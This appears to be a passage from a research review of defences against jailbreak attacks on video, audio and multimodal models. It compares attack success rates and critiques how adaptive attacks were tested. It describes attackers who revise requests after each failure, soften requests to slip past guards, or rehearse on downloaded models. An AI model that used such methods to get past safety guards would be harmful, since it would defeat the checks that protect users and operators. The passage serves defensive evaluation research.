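Video studies more often report human ratings, but these also need checking. Zou and colleagues' human ratings for TrajShield were close to the automatic judge's. In SafeCA's two main comparisons, however, the human ASR is 0.88 times the automatic ASR in 13 of the 14 results, to within a hundredth of a point. Independent ratings would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio, so without an explanation, SafeCA's human ratings shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

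The ratio does vary in SafeCA's tests on other generators, where the choice of judge changes the ranking. On CogVideo, SafeCA had the lowest ASR according to the automatic judge, at 27.56%. According to the human ratings, its ASR was 33.41%, higher than VideoEraser's 29.11% and SAFREE's 32.16%.

### Tests against an attacker who knows the defence

Few of these defences have a reported adaptive test. The table separates those that do from three whose reported results don't include one.

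| Defence | Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and decoding | revises the request after each failure | 38%, and 31% in a repeat run |
| The same, with re-screening | revises the request after each failure | 25% |
| JRS-Rem | has full access to the model and the defence | 6–14% |
| ALMGuard | knows the protective signal | about 66% |
| CleanVideo | has access to the model's internals | 22% and 28% |
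| SelfGuard | fully adaptive attacks left to future work | – |
| TrajShield | uses fixed, published attacks | about 6–21% |
| SafeCA | uses five fixed sets of attacks | 9.5–24.3% |

Some of SafeCA's five test sets contain prompts optimised to get past a generator, which are a harder test than plain requests, but these prompts weren't optimised against SafeCA itself. The T2VShield figures of 17 to 22% on Open-Sora also come from fixed prompts, as does the comparison of audio defences in which AEGIS did best. None of these results measures how well a defence holds against an attacker who adapts to it.

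JRS-Rem's result looks the most reassuring. Wei and colleagues gave the attacker full information, including the direction that the defence removes, and the ASR rose only from 12% for an unaware attacker to 14%. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a result like this as a sign that the test may be flawed, because knowing the defence should almost always help substantially. In one of the three versions that Wei and colleagues tried, the informed attacker did worse, at 6%. An attacker can always ignore what they know and get 12%, so the lower figure must reflect a poor search for attacks. The test also used a single altered image region for all 100 requests, on one old model. The result is useful evidence, but a stronger attack could well do better.

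*Blind, Not Weak* tested an adaptive attacker who knew how the pipeline worked and could revise each request up to eight times. Feedback raised the ASR from 7% to 38%. Letting the attacker also choose between text and images made no clear difference.

The pipeline answered 94% of these requests, but most of the answers were harmless because the attacker had made the requests milder to get them past the guard. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given an attack success rate of 94% instead of 38%.

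Both the 38% and the 25% with re-screening understate how vulnerable the pipeline is, though. On the same guard and model, the 11 fixed attacks succeeded on 68% of requests without re-screening and 43% with it. An attacker who could use both approaches would succeed at least that often.

### What defenders can say in reply

A safeguard can be useful without stopping every attacker. The attack on JRS-Rem required full access to the model's weights, which a closed service doesn't give its users. Most people who would misuse a service probably won't build their own attack, and a safeguard can still stop them. This argument is weaker once somebody publishes a working attack, because others can copy it with almost no effort.

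An operator can also slow down or ban an account during an attack, because an attacker who revises a request eight times leaves a record of blocked attempts. Tests on a pipeline that never reacts may therefore overstate what the same attacker could do to a real service. But a ban doesn't affect someone who practises on a downloaded model and submits only the finished attack, and some attacks do transfer between models.

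Patching a defence against known attacks may also do little to stop new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites experience with vision models, where training against a fixed set of attacks quickly failed against adaptive ones. Training worked better when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned. By the standard in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a patched defence needs a new adaptive test.

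The best argument for combining layers is that they can fail on different inputs. If two layers each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 4% get through both. If they miss the same attacks, 20% still get through. An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that both layers miss, so 4% is a best case. Adding SemanticSmooth to the re-screening pipeline cut ensemble ASR from 43% to 30%, which offers some support for combining layers, but the test used fixed attacks and over-refusal was still very high.

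### What a sound test would include

A good test would start with a varied set of attacks and report the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds, alongside the result for each attack. The set should include carriers the defence wasn't designed for, since an attacker can use them. A defence for images can be useful even if it doesn't stop attacks carried by code, but readers need to see both results.

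The adaptive attack should come after the developers have stopped changing the defence. They should state what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets per request, and compare the result with that of an attacker who ignores the defence. If the adaptive attacker does no better, the next step is to improve the attack.

A defence should be tested with only the information it would have in use. An earlier version of the combined system with SemanticSmooth had an ensemble attack success rate of 21%, but its internal judge had access to the original request in plain words. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge only the encoded version, the rate rose to 30%.

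Testers also need to measure over-refusal with the same settings that produced the ASR. The harmless test requests should include unusual ones and ones close to forbidden subjects. SelfGuard's false-alarm rate of about 20%, for example, came from a test on unusual harmless questions.

People should label a sample of outputs from every kind of attack in the test, without seeing the automatic verdicts, to check whether the judge makes more mistakes on some attacks than others. Such a difference could change the ranking of the defences. Tests should also be repeated. When Zhang and colleagues ran their whole set of configurations three times, individual ensemble attack success rates varied by up to ten points, more than the gap between many competing defences.

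*Blind, Not Weak* comes closest to this standard. It uses an attack ensemble and adaptive attacks, and it includes over-refusal rates and human checks of its judging. But its feedback-driven attacker was tested against only one guard and one model. All five of its guards also screened only the input, so the study can't show how many harmful answers an output check would have caught.
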